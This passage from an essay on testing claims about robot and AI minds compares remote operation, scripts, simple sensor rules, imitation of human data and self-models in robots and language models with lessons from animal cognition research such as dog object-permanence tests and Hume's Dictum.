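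1X did not hide that people sometimes control NEO remotely. An owner who wants NEO to do something it has not learned can book a session with a company employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. According to SMARTmania, the owner has to give the employee access, and rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while a person is in control. The company says that NEO will do basic chores alone and learn others over time. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what it could already do, and suggests that tasks longer than about 30 seconds were probably too much for it. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reported that the robot should reach its first American homes by the end of 2026.

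An owner who says "NEO knows where the glasses go" may therefore be right on Monday, when the robot's own software put them away, and wrong on Tuesday, when an employee in California was operating the robot. Such a claim needs to specify a time and a task. The colour of the robot's lights at that moment is better evidence of whether the software or a person was in control than how sensibly the robot behaved.

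People who see only a video of a robot may not be told whether it was acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked whether ten videos by robot makers, or the makers' pages, gave this information. Three videos were labelled as showing a robot acting by itself, all by the company Figure. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site could not check the tenth, which was from 1X. The sample is small and the site chose it. The site also warns that a label records what a company states, not what the robot did. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, but it leaves the question open, which viewers might not realise.

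Cutting a robot's connection can show that it depends on a remote person or system, but not which. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator had apparently disconnected, but a robot whose language model runs in a distant data centre would also fall silent if its connection were cut. A better experiment borrows Pfungst's idea of keeping the answer from the questioner. The experimenter lets the robot's software see a card but blanks the card out of the video that any operator would receive. If the robot still names the card, no operator supplied the answer. In other trials, only the operator sees the card, and a robot that names it is relying on the operator. This experiment requires the manufacturer's help, which is also the quickest way to get the control logs.

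### A script

A robot that nobody is controlling may still be reciting lines that somebody wrote beforehand. NAO's plea not to be switched off was scripted, as were Robovie's complaints at the closet door. An experimenter can test for a script by keeping the trigger the same and changing the circumstances that the words should depend on. Suppose a robot says it is afraid of the dark whenever someone reaches for its off switch. The experimenter could reach for the switch in bright sunshine, explain that the robot will stay on and only its speaker will go off, or tell it that its battery is overheating and will be ruined unless it shuts down. A fixed script would produce the same sentence each time, so it is not a good explanation if the robot's objection changes to suit each situation.

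Descartes had a similar test in mind. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, he thought a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could not arrange words suitably in all the circumstances that people can. He took this general ability as the sign of reason. Language models now have much of this ability in conversation, so either they reason or Descartes was wrong about what it shows.

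In principle, a script could pass any conversational test of limited length. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks each one up. It would converse as well as a person, yet few people would call it intelligent. No engineer could build one, because even with only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need entries for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Sensible answers to varied and unexpected questions are therefore good evidence that a real robot is not following a pure script. A milder version of the problem remains, because a language model's training data may have included the same question and its answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses Blockheads to argue that good performance has to be backed by evidence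 about how the model processes information.

### A simple rule from sensor to motor

A robot with very few parts can also respond flexibly without a script or an operator. The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two such robots, Elmer and Elsie, in Bristol in the late 1940s, and called them tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch contact under its shell, two motors, and two vacuum tubes, which he compared to a brain of two cells. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland uses Walter's notes and circuit diagrams to reconstruct how they worked. In the dark, a tortoise crept in loops while its sensor rotated. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the tortoise moved forward faster. A very bright light made it veer away, and a bump made it push, turn and recoil until it was free.

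Together, these rules produced behaviour that looked intelligent. The tortoise pushed aside lightweight objects on the floor as it travelled, and sometimes seemed to line them up neatly along the wall. Placed between two equal lights, it went to one and then often to the other, although one might expect a machine to get stuck halfway. Walter saw the tidiness as refined behaviour produced by elementary reflexes, not as an attempt to tidy up. He explained the choice of light by the turning sensor, which always reached one light first.

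Walter made a bolder claim about the tortoises' behaviour in front of a mirror. Each had a small headlamp, which he had added to show when the steering motor was running. When the sensor picked up the lamp's reflection, the steering motor stopped and the lamp went out. Without the light, the motor started again and the lamp came back on. The tortoise flickered and jigged as this cycle repeated. In 1950 Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal behave like this "would be justified in attributing to it a capacity for self-recognition". *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reprints his 1953 version, in which he compared the machine to "a clumsy Narcissus" and said the same behaviour in an animal might count as evidence of some self-awareness. In a 1954 talk he admitted that the behaviour had surprised him, although he should have been able to predict it.

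Walter's reason was that the dance occurred "always and only" when the tortoise was responding to its own reflection. If that is true, an observer could reliably infer from the dance that there is a mirror in front of the tortoise. But a smoke alarm that sounds always and only when there is a fire doesn't have a concept of fire. To attribute self-recognition to the tortoise, we would need a reason to think that something inside it distinguishes the tortoise from other things, and the circuit explains the dance without that.

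The two explanations also predict different things. If we cover the mirror and put a lamp in front of the tortoise, wired to switch on and off with its headlamp, the circuit should produce the same dance, although there is no reflection to recognise. If we then replace the lamp with the uncovered mirror and tape over the headlamp, the dance should stop, even though the tortoise's reflection is still there. I can predict both results from the wiring, without a working tortoise.

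The records of the dance are also doubtful. Holland examined a photograph that Walter seems to have used as an illustration, in which Elsie carries a candle so that a long exposure would trace her path. The candle was much brighter than the headlamp and, unlike the headlamp, stayed lit when the steering stopped. Holland thinks the trace probably shows Elsie approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* cites a remark its writer heard in 2009 that a laboratory with replica tortoises had not managed to reproduce the behaviour satisfactorily. A BBC film of the robots is also an unreliable record, because part of it runs at double speed and someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering so that she would head straight for her hutch. It is therefore uncertain what Elsie did at the mirror, even before anyone mixes inference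 with observation as Romanes's correspondents did.

Walter's 1950 sentence can be read as criticising biologists for a standard of self-recognition so loose that a robot with a lamp and two vacuum tubes could meet it. That reading is more useful today, but he seems to have been making a positive claim as well, because a later account of the photographs, which he at least approved, suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the environment.

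He also explained why observation alone is not enough. If two elements, A and B, each produce their own behaviour, an observer can tell whether neither is active, only A, only B, or both independently. But if A is driving B, the observer sees the same behaviour as when B is active alone. Of the seven possible arrangements, Walter counted three (A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other) that a researcher could identify only by interfering with the system.

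The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg illustrated the same difficulty in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, which describes a series of imaginary machines. The early ones have two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. How they move depends on whether each sensor drives the wheel on its own side or the opposite one, and on whether light speeds the wheel up or slows it down.

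| Wiring | Effect of light on the wheel | What the vehicle does near a lamp | Observer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | Speeds it up | Turns away, and hurries while close | Fear |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | Turns towards the lamp and charges | Aggression |
| Same side | Slows it down | Turns towards the lamp and comes to rest | Love |
| Crossed | Slows it down | Lingers, then turns away and leaves | Affection, with a wandering eye |

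In the first row, a lamp on the left gives the left sensor more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns right. Crossing the two wires reverses the turn, and "fear" becomes "aggression". Notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg as saying that we are tempted to use psychological language although "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". The temptation grows as he adds parts. Course notes from Sarah Lawrence College describe a later vehicle that seems to have values, and another that appears to ponder its decisions, so observers might credit it with free will.

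One way to test whether the vehicle is "frightened" of the lamp is to place the lamp straight ahead. Both sensors then receive the same amount of light, both wheels speed up equally, and the vehicle may drive into the lamp it supposedly fears. Another test is to switch off the lamp. A frightened mouse stays hidden for a while after the cat has gone, but the vehicle's speed depends only on the light reaching it now, so its "fear" ends when the light does. The vehicle therefore lacks even a functional state of fear, which would have to persist and affect what it did next.

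Braitenberg's law of uphill analysis and downhill invention holds that it is easier to build a machine that does something than to work out from outside how an existing one does it. Cosma Shalizi notes the hopeful implication that nature's own mechanisms may be less complicated than they look. The downhill direction is not trivial either, because an engineer who knows every wire may still have to run the machine to learn what it will do. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* describes a later book that needed 250 pages to work out the paths that vehicles like Braitenberg's can take.

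### Imitation learned from human data

Unlike the tortoises, a robot that speaks through a language model draws on descriptions of people. This creates what Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call the gaming problem, in which a system without feelings can use human-generated training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them (YFile, 2023). This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. People write that they are lonely, afraid or in pain, and a model learns to continue such writing, so its output contains the signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything.

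Animals do not raise this problem in the same way. Birch points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that a researcher who sees signs of feeling in a mouse need not worry that the mouse has learned everything humans find persuasive. Even Clever Hans, who learned to respond to people's movements, had not learned from their writing.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. For example, if a model that feels fear would write "I'm afraid of being switched off" in a certain conversation with probability 0.9, and a model that only imitates fear would do so with probability 0.85, the ratio is about 1.06. These figures are invented, but a ratio so close to 1 would barely change anyone's mind. Denials can be just as uninformative, because companies can train a model to say that it has no feelings, and a model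 with feelings would presumably learn to say this too.

The same problem applies to movements. SMARTmania reports that every session in which an employee steers NEO also helps train the robot's software. The robot may therefore learn an employee's gentle way of handing over a cup and later repeat it without being steered. The lights would then correctly show that nobody is in control, but the gentleness would still not be evidence of care.

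Fluent language makes apparent signs of a mind harder to discount. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in humanlike language, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They discuss the view of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a consistent performance would not show that the impression was correct, because a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

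The gaming problem is a good reason to distrust a robot's displays of feeling, but a weaker reason to doubt its abilities. A robot that imitates grief produces only the signs of grief, such as sighs. But a robot that imitates someone finding the kitchen does find it, and if it can do so in an unfamiliar house, it is hard to call its ability to plan a route fake.

One way to test for imitation is to remove what the system could have imitated. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed questioning an AI that had been cut off from information about consciousness, to see whether it would still arrive at ideas such as a mind outliving its body. If it did, imitation would be a poor explanation. But a model needs a lot of text to learn to converse, and people mention feelings in nearly all of it, from novels to restaurant reviews. A model trained without any of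 those mentions might not understand the questions.

Another approach is to look at choices instead of statements. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), which Birch co-wrote, had language models play a game for points in which some options came with a stated amount of pain or pleasure. Scientific American reports that the study was based on work in which hermit crabs received electric shocks of varying strength and abandoned their shells at a certain level of pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was high enough. This test goes beyond asking a model how it feels, but imitation can explain the result too, because the training data contain many examples of people giving up money or prizes to avoid pain. The models also received only a written description of pain, unlike the crabs, which received real shocks.

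Birch concludes that researchers should look beneath behaviour for computational features associated with feeling. For example, an experimenter could alter an internal state that supposedly works like fear while keeping the conversation the same. If the model's reports and choices changed together, that would be evidence that the state functions like fear, though a model could have such a state without feeling fear.

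Andrews and Birch leave open the possibility that a machine could feel. They argue that if engineers copied the functional organisation of an animal's brain in silicon, the change of material alone would not justify dropping precautions. The gaming problem concerns systems that learn from human data, so a crude emulation of a worm's brain might provide clearer evidence of feeling than an eloquent robot.

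### A general internal model

The last explanation is that the robot uses a model of itself or the world to handle situations nobody prepared it for. Claims that a robot recognises itself or is self-aware usually rest on a model of this kind, but three well-known cases are quite different from each other.

Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati gave Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University, a program that compared the movements in its camera images with the commands sent to its arm. For each moving thing in view, the program calculated which of three explanations fitted best: it was part of Nico, something else moving by itself, or an inanimate object. The robot's reflection moved when its arm did, so the program classified the reflection as part of Nico. In 2012, Justin Hart and Scassellati had Nico learn how its arm and cameras were related, then use the arm's reflection to calculate where a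 mirror was and where the reflected objects actually were.

Unlike Elsie, Nico could therefore check what it saw against an internal record of its own movements, so covering a lamp would not make it fail. But Gold and Scassellati's program defined "self" as "whatever moves when I send commands to my arm", so it would presumably also classify a person who copied the arm closely enough as Nico. In the standard mirror test for animals, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, a chimpanzee uses a mirror to find a mark on its own face. Nico's program contained no information about what its face should look like.

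In 2015, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues adapted a puzzle about wise men for three NAO robots. They told the robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which would stop them speaking, and the third a placebo. They had actually silenced two robots with a button. When the experimenter asked which pill each had received, one robot stood up and said it didn't know. It then corrected itself, saying it could now prove it had not received the dumbing pill.

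The robot's software contained a logical reasoner, which proved that a robot that received the dumbing pill cannot speak, this robot has just spoken, and so this robot did not receive the pill. This is real inference, and much better than a recording of the same sentence. The second premise is the interesting one because the robot has to attribute the voice to itself. If the program treats any NAO voice as its own, then playing a recording beside a silenced robot should lead it to conclude, falsely, that it did not receive the pill. Changing the rules would be a good way to test whether the robot is following a script. A reasoner given the rule that the pill makes robots whisper, rather than silencing them, should reach a different answer. Bringsjord was trying to build robots that pass tests of self-consciousness, and did not claim that passing one meant the robot felt anything.

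Self-modelling robots provide better evidence of a general model. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out how its body was put together. It made a movement, generated several models of its body that fitted the sensor readings, and chose a next movement for which the models predicted different results. It thus tested rival explanations much as an experimenter should. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and found a new way to walk. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues had a robot arm move in front of five cameras while a neural network learned which parts of space the arm would occupy in any position. The arm could then use this model to plan movements around obstacles.

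Here the evidence favours the higher explanation over the lower ones. The walking robot had no script for losing half a leg, and a fixed rule from sensor to motor would have kept it limping. An engineer can also delete the self-model and see whether the recovery disappears. Lipson has called such modelling a primitive form of self-awareness. The phrase is defensible in a functional sense, provided that listeners understand that the robot models the shape and movement of its body. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it represents its own beliefs, let alone that it minds being damaged.

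Company announcements should be tested in the same way. In a press release, 1X says that the World Model controlling NEO has "human-like understanding" and that the robot can now act in countless situations. The second claim is easier to test. Independent testers could take NEO into an unfamiliar kitchen, confirm that nobody is operating it, and ask it to do tasks that are not in its training data. Success would support the claim that it has a general model, and the testers could then vary the tasks to find where the model fails.

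### Whether knowing the mechanism disproves the mind

Many people think that once we know how a robot works, there is no mind left to discuss. Braitenberg's remark about putting everything into the vehicles ourselves can suggest this view, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar argument about language models. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes his argument that if we are open to their being conscious, we must also be open to the idea that a Word document of a conversation contains dormant minds that wake whenever someone loads it. Chiang thinks we can rule this out without fully understanding consciousness.

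The standard reply is that brains have mechanisms too, as Shevlin pointed out. When neuroscientists trace part of a person's fear to particular circuits, they learn what produces the fear, but they don't conclude that she was never afraid.

Some discoveries about a robot's mechanism count against attributing a mental state to it. If an engineer finds that "I'm scared" is a line of text triggered by a timer, there is no state of fear for it to express. Nico's program shows how the robot identifies its arm, which confirms a modest claim about self-recognition and rules out a grander one. Such attributions depend on whether the mechanism contains something that does the job the mental word describes. Chiang's example relies on our finding the conclusion absurd and does not examine this question. A saved document does no computing until somebody runs a model on it, so his opponents can accept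 that the document has no mind and still ask whether the running process has one.

de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, takes a different approach. Age of Empires II is a strategy game from 1999 with an editor in which players can build their own maps. De Wynter used it to make logic gates of a type called NAND, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Windows Central's *I read this Age of Empires II essay on human attributes* explains that he built them from palisade walls, grass and bridges, with goats carrying the signals. Any logic circuit can be made by combining enough NAND gates. He went on to build and train a tiny neural network that learned to switch on only when both of its inputs were on, and proved that the game could in principle carry out any computation.

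A large enough map could therefore run a language model. It would answer prompts the same way a computer running the model would, though slowly, and an onlooker would see goats moving instead of a reply appearing in a chat window. De Wynter says LEGO or the Greater Boston Area would also work. He argues that people's interpretation of a system can change with its material even when its answers stay the same, so researchers need explicit criteria for what they are measuring. He does not argue that language models lack understanding or morality.

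This is a convincing warning about impressions. If the goats and the chat window carry out the same computation, an observer who sees understanding only in the chat window must be responding to the presentation. But the argument doesn't show that understanding is missing. A functionalist can accept that the enormous goat machine would understand, while someone who finds that absurd will conclude that the computation was never enough. Windows Central takes the experiment to mean that anyone who credits language models with anxiety must say the same of the game, given enough time and complexity. That follows only if anxiety depends on computation alone, and only for a map that runs an entire language model. The network de Wynter built has just two inputs, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it.

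De Wynter also argues that experiments lead to circular or uninformative conclusions if they assume from the start that a system has or lacks human attributes. As Summarised Essays' *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026) explains, a researcher who assumes that the attributes exist and gets a positive result has only repeated her assumption. If the result is negative, she cannot tell whether the hypothesis was false or the experiment faulty. According to Windows Central, De Wynter surveyed over 300 recent papers and found that more than half assumed that language models have human attributes, and that 77 per cent of those that set out to show such attributes concluded that they exist.

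His remedy is a "null assumption", under which researchers measure behaviour without treating it as evidence for or against the attributes. They may report that a model produced an explanation, but not that it understood. This helps against careless wording, but it is stricter than the argument justifies. An experiment in any science can fail because of a hidden fault, and scientists deal with this by varying the test. A researcher can also ask what would happen after an injury if a robot had a self-model, without assuming that it has one. As a permanent rule, the null assumption would resemble the prohibitive canon, and would forbid us to say that the four-legged robot had a model of its body even after engineers had found the model and watched it change.

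The argument from odd materials, such as a computer made of goats, has less force for robots than for chatbots. A chatbot made of goats could take a century to reply and still hold a conversation, but a robot has to catch a falling cup before it reaches the floor. Speed is part of what a robot can do in the world, and a controller made of goats would be too slow. Engineers cannot tell from the code whether speed or material also matters to felt experience. Babic and Wilson argue that nobody can establish whether today's AI systems are conscious, and that this is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future.

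## When a failed test does not show that a mind is absent

Failing a test is evidence that an animal or machine lacks an ability only if the test gave it a fair chance to use that ability. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether dogs get that chance in tests of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget developed the tests for young children. In the easier one, visible displacement, a child watches someone put a toy into one of several boxes and then has to find it. Children can do this at about 12 months. In the harder one, invisible displacement, the experimenter puts the toy into a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there, and shows the child the empty container. The child has to work out that the toy is behind the screen, which most children cannot do until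 they are about two.

### Dogs and the moving container

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses dogs to show how a badly chosen test can hide an ability. Dogs are good at finding an object they have seen being hidden (visible displacement), but much less reliable when it is moved inside a container (invisible displacement). According to the paper, early researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence because they failed at invisible displacement. Later researchers found that the moving container was distracting the dogs, and newer tests suggest that they do have the ability.

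*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reports that early experimenters claimed dogs could also pass the harder invisible displacement test, in which an object is moved while hidden in a container. Doubts arose later, when other researchers varied where the container ended up. In *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs*, Fiset and LeBlanc (2007) tested 11 dogs and found that they searched mainly according to the container's final position and, to a lesser extent, according to where the experimenter was. A dog that looks near the container will pass whenever the container stops beside the right box. If the first dogs passed this way, the original mistake was to credit them with more understanding than they had shown.

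But a dog that follows the container may also fail for a reason unrelated to object permanence. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, used a container in the visible test, where the dog can see where the object goes. The dogs did worse than they did without it. The container therefore lowers a dog's score even when the dog doesn't have to infer where the object went. This makes failure weaker evidence that dogs can't follow an invisible movement, though it doesn't show that they can.

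To show that, an experimenter would have to remove the distraction but keep the hidden movement. Lea and Osthaus describe an unconventional attempt. Experimenters put a box at each end of a beam, hid food in one box while the dog watched, and then turned the beam. After a half turn, which swapped the boxes, the dogs chose correctly only 34 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. After a quarter turn they were right 82 per cent of the time. The experimenters suspected that the half turn confused the dogs because the scene looked the same as before, with an empty box where the full one had been. So they left the beam still and led other dogs halfway round it, and these dogs were right 81 per cent of the time. When a screen hid a quarter turn, the dogs did no better than chance, so they weren't finding the food by smell.

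The failures after a half turn were thus a poor guide to what dogs can do. But the successes may have a lower explanation. A dog that has linked one box with food can watch that box as it moves, without thinking about the food inside.

Researchers can also measure how long dogs look, which avoids both the container and the search. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Zentall and Pattison report that dogs look longer when a screen seems to pass through an object behind it, or when an object seems to have changed colour or size behind the screen. These results suggest that dogs expect a hidden object to stay where it is and remain the same, but they don't show that dogs can infer that it has moved. Dogs clearly go on searching for things that have disappeared, and the dispute is now about whether they can make this harder inference. Zentall and Pattison think they can, but Lea and Osthaus say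 that most recent experimenters explain success at invisible displacement by associative learning.

An animal can also fail because it never makes a choice. When researchers test whether apes can follow a pointing finger to a cup, the apes usually sit in a cage for the experimenter's safety, while dogs do the same test in the open. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs in a child's playpen. In one study the dogs followed pointing as well as before but more often chose no cup. In another, the dogs did no better than chance and again more often chose no cup. These mixed results are a reason not to compare a caged ape's score directly with a free dog's. Some experimenters treat a refusal separately from a wrong answer. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* tested 84 dogs and left out eight that had not approached any of the objects.

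### Anthropofabulation

A test may also be unfair because of how researchers define the ability. In *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean defining a mental ability by an exaggerated view of human performance. An animal then fails because it can't do something that people seldom do either.

His main example is theory of mind. Both sides agree that chimpanzees have sometimes responded to what others can see when competing for food, but have mostly failed in cooperative tasks. Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn do not count the successes as theory of mind, because they think it requires reasoning about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings. He wrote that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". If he is right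 about adults, his definition excludes much of what people do when they understand one another.

Buckner also shows why some mistakes are poor evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Suppose a low-ranking monkey often runs from a dominant one that isn't angry. Missing real anger could get it killed, and running away unnecessarily does it little harm, so it does well to run at the slightest sign of anger. A researcher who counted its false alarms might wrongly conclude that it was bad at recognising anger.

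As a remedy, Buckner proposes a principle based on a passage the philosopher David Hume published in 1739. Hume thought that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. He complained that philosophers described thinking as too subtle even for "children and the common people in our own species". Under Buckner's version, Hume's Dictum, researchers should choose criteria they can apply fairly to both humans and animals, set them at the level of children and typical adults, and be as sceptical about humans as about animals. For example, a person who says she is reliving a past event may be mistaken, since people sometimes report remembering events that never happened.

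The conditions of a test also affect whether it is fair. The primatologist Christophe Boesch found that nearly every experiment comparing theory of mind in humans and chimpanzees gave the humans some advantage. Children worked with members of their own species, sometimes with their parents nearby, while captive chimpanzees had to work with humans. An animal's experience can also affect the results. In 1996, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees failed a range of tests of what they understood about seeing. In 2008, other researchers reported that their chimpanzees had passed some of the same tests, and suggested the difference was that these animals had spent more time working with people.

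Hume's Dictum doesn't specify how old the children should be. Many animals could meet a standard set by six-month-olds, but none could meet one set by 20-year-olds. Buckner suggests using children too young to have had much of the learning or culture that an animal could never be given. This is sensible but leaves the exact age open to argument. On the half-turn test with the beam, children of two and a half also do badly, so failing it is hardly a reason to deny that a dog has an ability we credit to toddlers.

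Sceptics can reply that the exceptional human abilities are the interesting ones. Buckner doesn't object to studying them, as long as researchers give them a separate name and don't treat them as the only genuine form of an ability that others have attributed to animals. His principle rules out denying that chimpanzees have a theory of mind because of a standard that most people would fail, but it can't show that chimpanzees have one.

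### Competence and performance in language models

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz propose that researchers who give psychological tests to AI systems should adopt the methods of comparative psychology, which has more than a century's experience of both over-attribution and under-attribution. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain how under-attribution arises with language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite competence because of panic in the exam. They think researchers are quick to suspect that a language model has succeeded without competence, but slow to consider that it may have failed despite having it.

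They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure unrelated to the competence being tested. In one of their examples, researchers testing whether language models are sensitive to grammar could ask a model which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they could measure which one the model treats as more probable. The models often did better on the second measure. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from following the rules.

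Arithmetic is a clearer case. Software splits text into tokens, which are groups of characters that a language model handles as single symbols, so the model does not receive a number digit by digit. A common number such as 100 may be one token. Suppose the software splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Then 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12. To add them, the model has to line up the 7 with the 2 inside the token 12. If the software split from the right, the tokens would be 1, 234 and 567, and 89 and 012. The model could then add the matching groups (567 + 012 = 579 and 234 + 89 = 323) and put the 1 in front to get 1,323,579.

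A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model can't add or that the way the software splits numbers has misaligned the digits. A researcher can find out which by changing the split and keeping the sum the same. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse in which models did much better at arithmetic once the researchers had reduced this problem. The result explains some failures of models from that time, but it shouldn't be read as a limit on current ones. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model with access to a programming tool can have a program do the sum. A correct answer from the program then shows that the model can use the tool, which is a different skill from adding.

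The time a model has for processing also matters. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With only a few internal steps, the model favoured the answer "jars". With more steps, the same model favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A test that used only the lower limit would have underestimated the model.

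Sometimes a network fails a test because something inside it interferes with an ability it already has. Researchers trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that five hours after nine is two. The network developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until further training removed them. Until then, its scores on new sums were low, and the researchers knew the general method was already there only because they had examined the network's workings.

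### Success by unfamiliar means

People can also discount successes too readily. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a language model lacks a real competence if it succeeds in a different way from humans. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. A model that only looked up memorised sums, as Blockhead looks up replies, would not be competent, because it could not work out a sum it had not memorised.

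Asking how widely an unfamiliar method works is therefore not chauvinism. Voudouris and colleagues discuss networks that identify objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but that lose this accuracy after changes too small for people to see. They conclude that the networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Recognition that fails this easily would be a problem even if people recognised objects by texture too.

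A robot might recognise a visitor by the radio signal from her phone. Humans don't recognise each other this way, but it might work better than a camera in a dark corridor. If she lends the phone to her brother and the robot greets him by her name, it has been recognising the phone. If it also uses her voice and her walk, and detects that they don't match the phone, there is a better case that it recognises her. Millière and Rathkopf's argument is about cognitive abilities. It is less convincing for pain or nausea, which on Shevlin's view may depend on the mechanism as well as on what it achieves.

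### A robot that mishears

Testing a social robot involves obstacles that a typed conversation doesn't have. Suppose a resident of a care home tells a robot, "My sister was coming on Tuesday, but now it's Thursday." Later she asks when her sister is coming, and the robot says Tuesday. Its software may be unable to revise something it has already been told, or the microphone may have missed the end of the sentence because a lunch trolley rattled past.

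An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving the robot the same words as text, which bypasses the microphone. The experimenter can also ask the robot to repeat the spoken sentence, which tests the same hearing without requiring the robot to revise the date.

| Repeats the spoken sentence | Answers correctly from text | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Poor hearing |
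| Yes | No | Cannot revise the date |
| No | No | Perhaps both |
| Yes | Yes | Something else, such as a delay |

The person typing must enter exactly what the resident said, including any hesitations. If he tidies it up to "her sister is coming on Thursday", he has done the revising for the robot, much as a hidden operator might. The experimenter can also play the audio the robot recorded to several people. If they can't tell which day the sister is coming either, the robot's wrong answer is no evidence that it failed to understand.

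The same approach works for a camera. If the robot can't tell which cup a resident is pointing at, the experimenter can replace the dim live picture with a sharp one of the same scene, without marking the cup. Delays need a different check. A resident who waits four seconds for a reply may assume that the robot hasn't heard her and ask something else. The answer to her first question then sounds like a silly answer to the second. The experimenter can use the robot's log to match each reply with the question that prompted it, or use a light to signal that the robot is still preparing an answer.

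A likelihood ratio shows how much such controls can strengthen the evidence from a failure. Suppose that in a noisy lobby, a robot that can revise dates would still fail 70 per cent of the time, and one that can't would fail 95 per cent of the time. A failure is then only 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, times as likely from a robot that lacks the ability as from one that has it. If typing the sentence cuts the capable robot's failures to 10 per cent and leaves the other's unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. These invented figures show why one failure with typed input can be stronger evidence than several with speech in a noisy lobby.

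Even if the microphone is to blame, the robot still misunderstands residents at lunchtime. Its competence under ideal conditions matters to someone asking whether the software can follow a conversation, but a nurse who wants to know whether it will pass on a message correctly needs to know how it performs in the lobby.

### When an excuse counts

A sceptic may object that excuses like these can protect any claim from refutation. When the robot fails, its maker can blame the microphone, then the lighting, then the wording of the question. Von Osten could likewise have explained Hans's failures by saying that the horse was tired.

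Excuses for a failed test can themselves be tested. Pfungst ruled out tiredness by alternating the types of trial he gave the horse Clever Hans. If a robot fails because of its microphone, it should succeed when it gets the words as text. An excuse should therefore count only if the animal or robot succeeds once the obstacle is removed.

Restored performance is not sufficient evidence of an auxiliary demand, because an experimenter could also restore it by giving the answer away. Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary demand both to lower performance and to be conceptually independent of the ability under test. The noise of a trolley is clearly independent of the ability to revise a date. The second condition is harder to meet with dogs, since an experimenter who removes the hidden movement along with the container also reduces the need for the ability under test.

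People can disagree about whether a skill that a test requires is independent of the ability it is meant to measure. Language models solved puzzles in which they had to change one string of letters in the same way as another, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting the positions of letters, which the models did badly without a programming tool. If numbering the letters for a model restored its performance, this would support Webb's explanation, but a critic could still say that keeping track of the order is part of seeing the analogy. The two sides would have to agree on whether it is before the test, as Beckers and colleagues recommend for disputes about animals.

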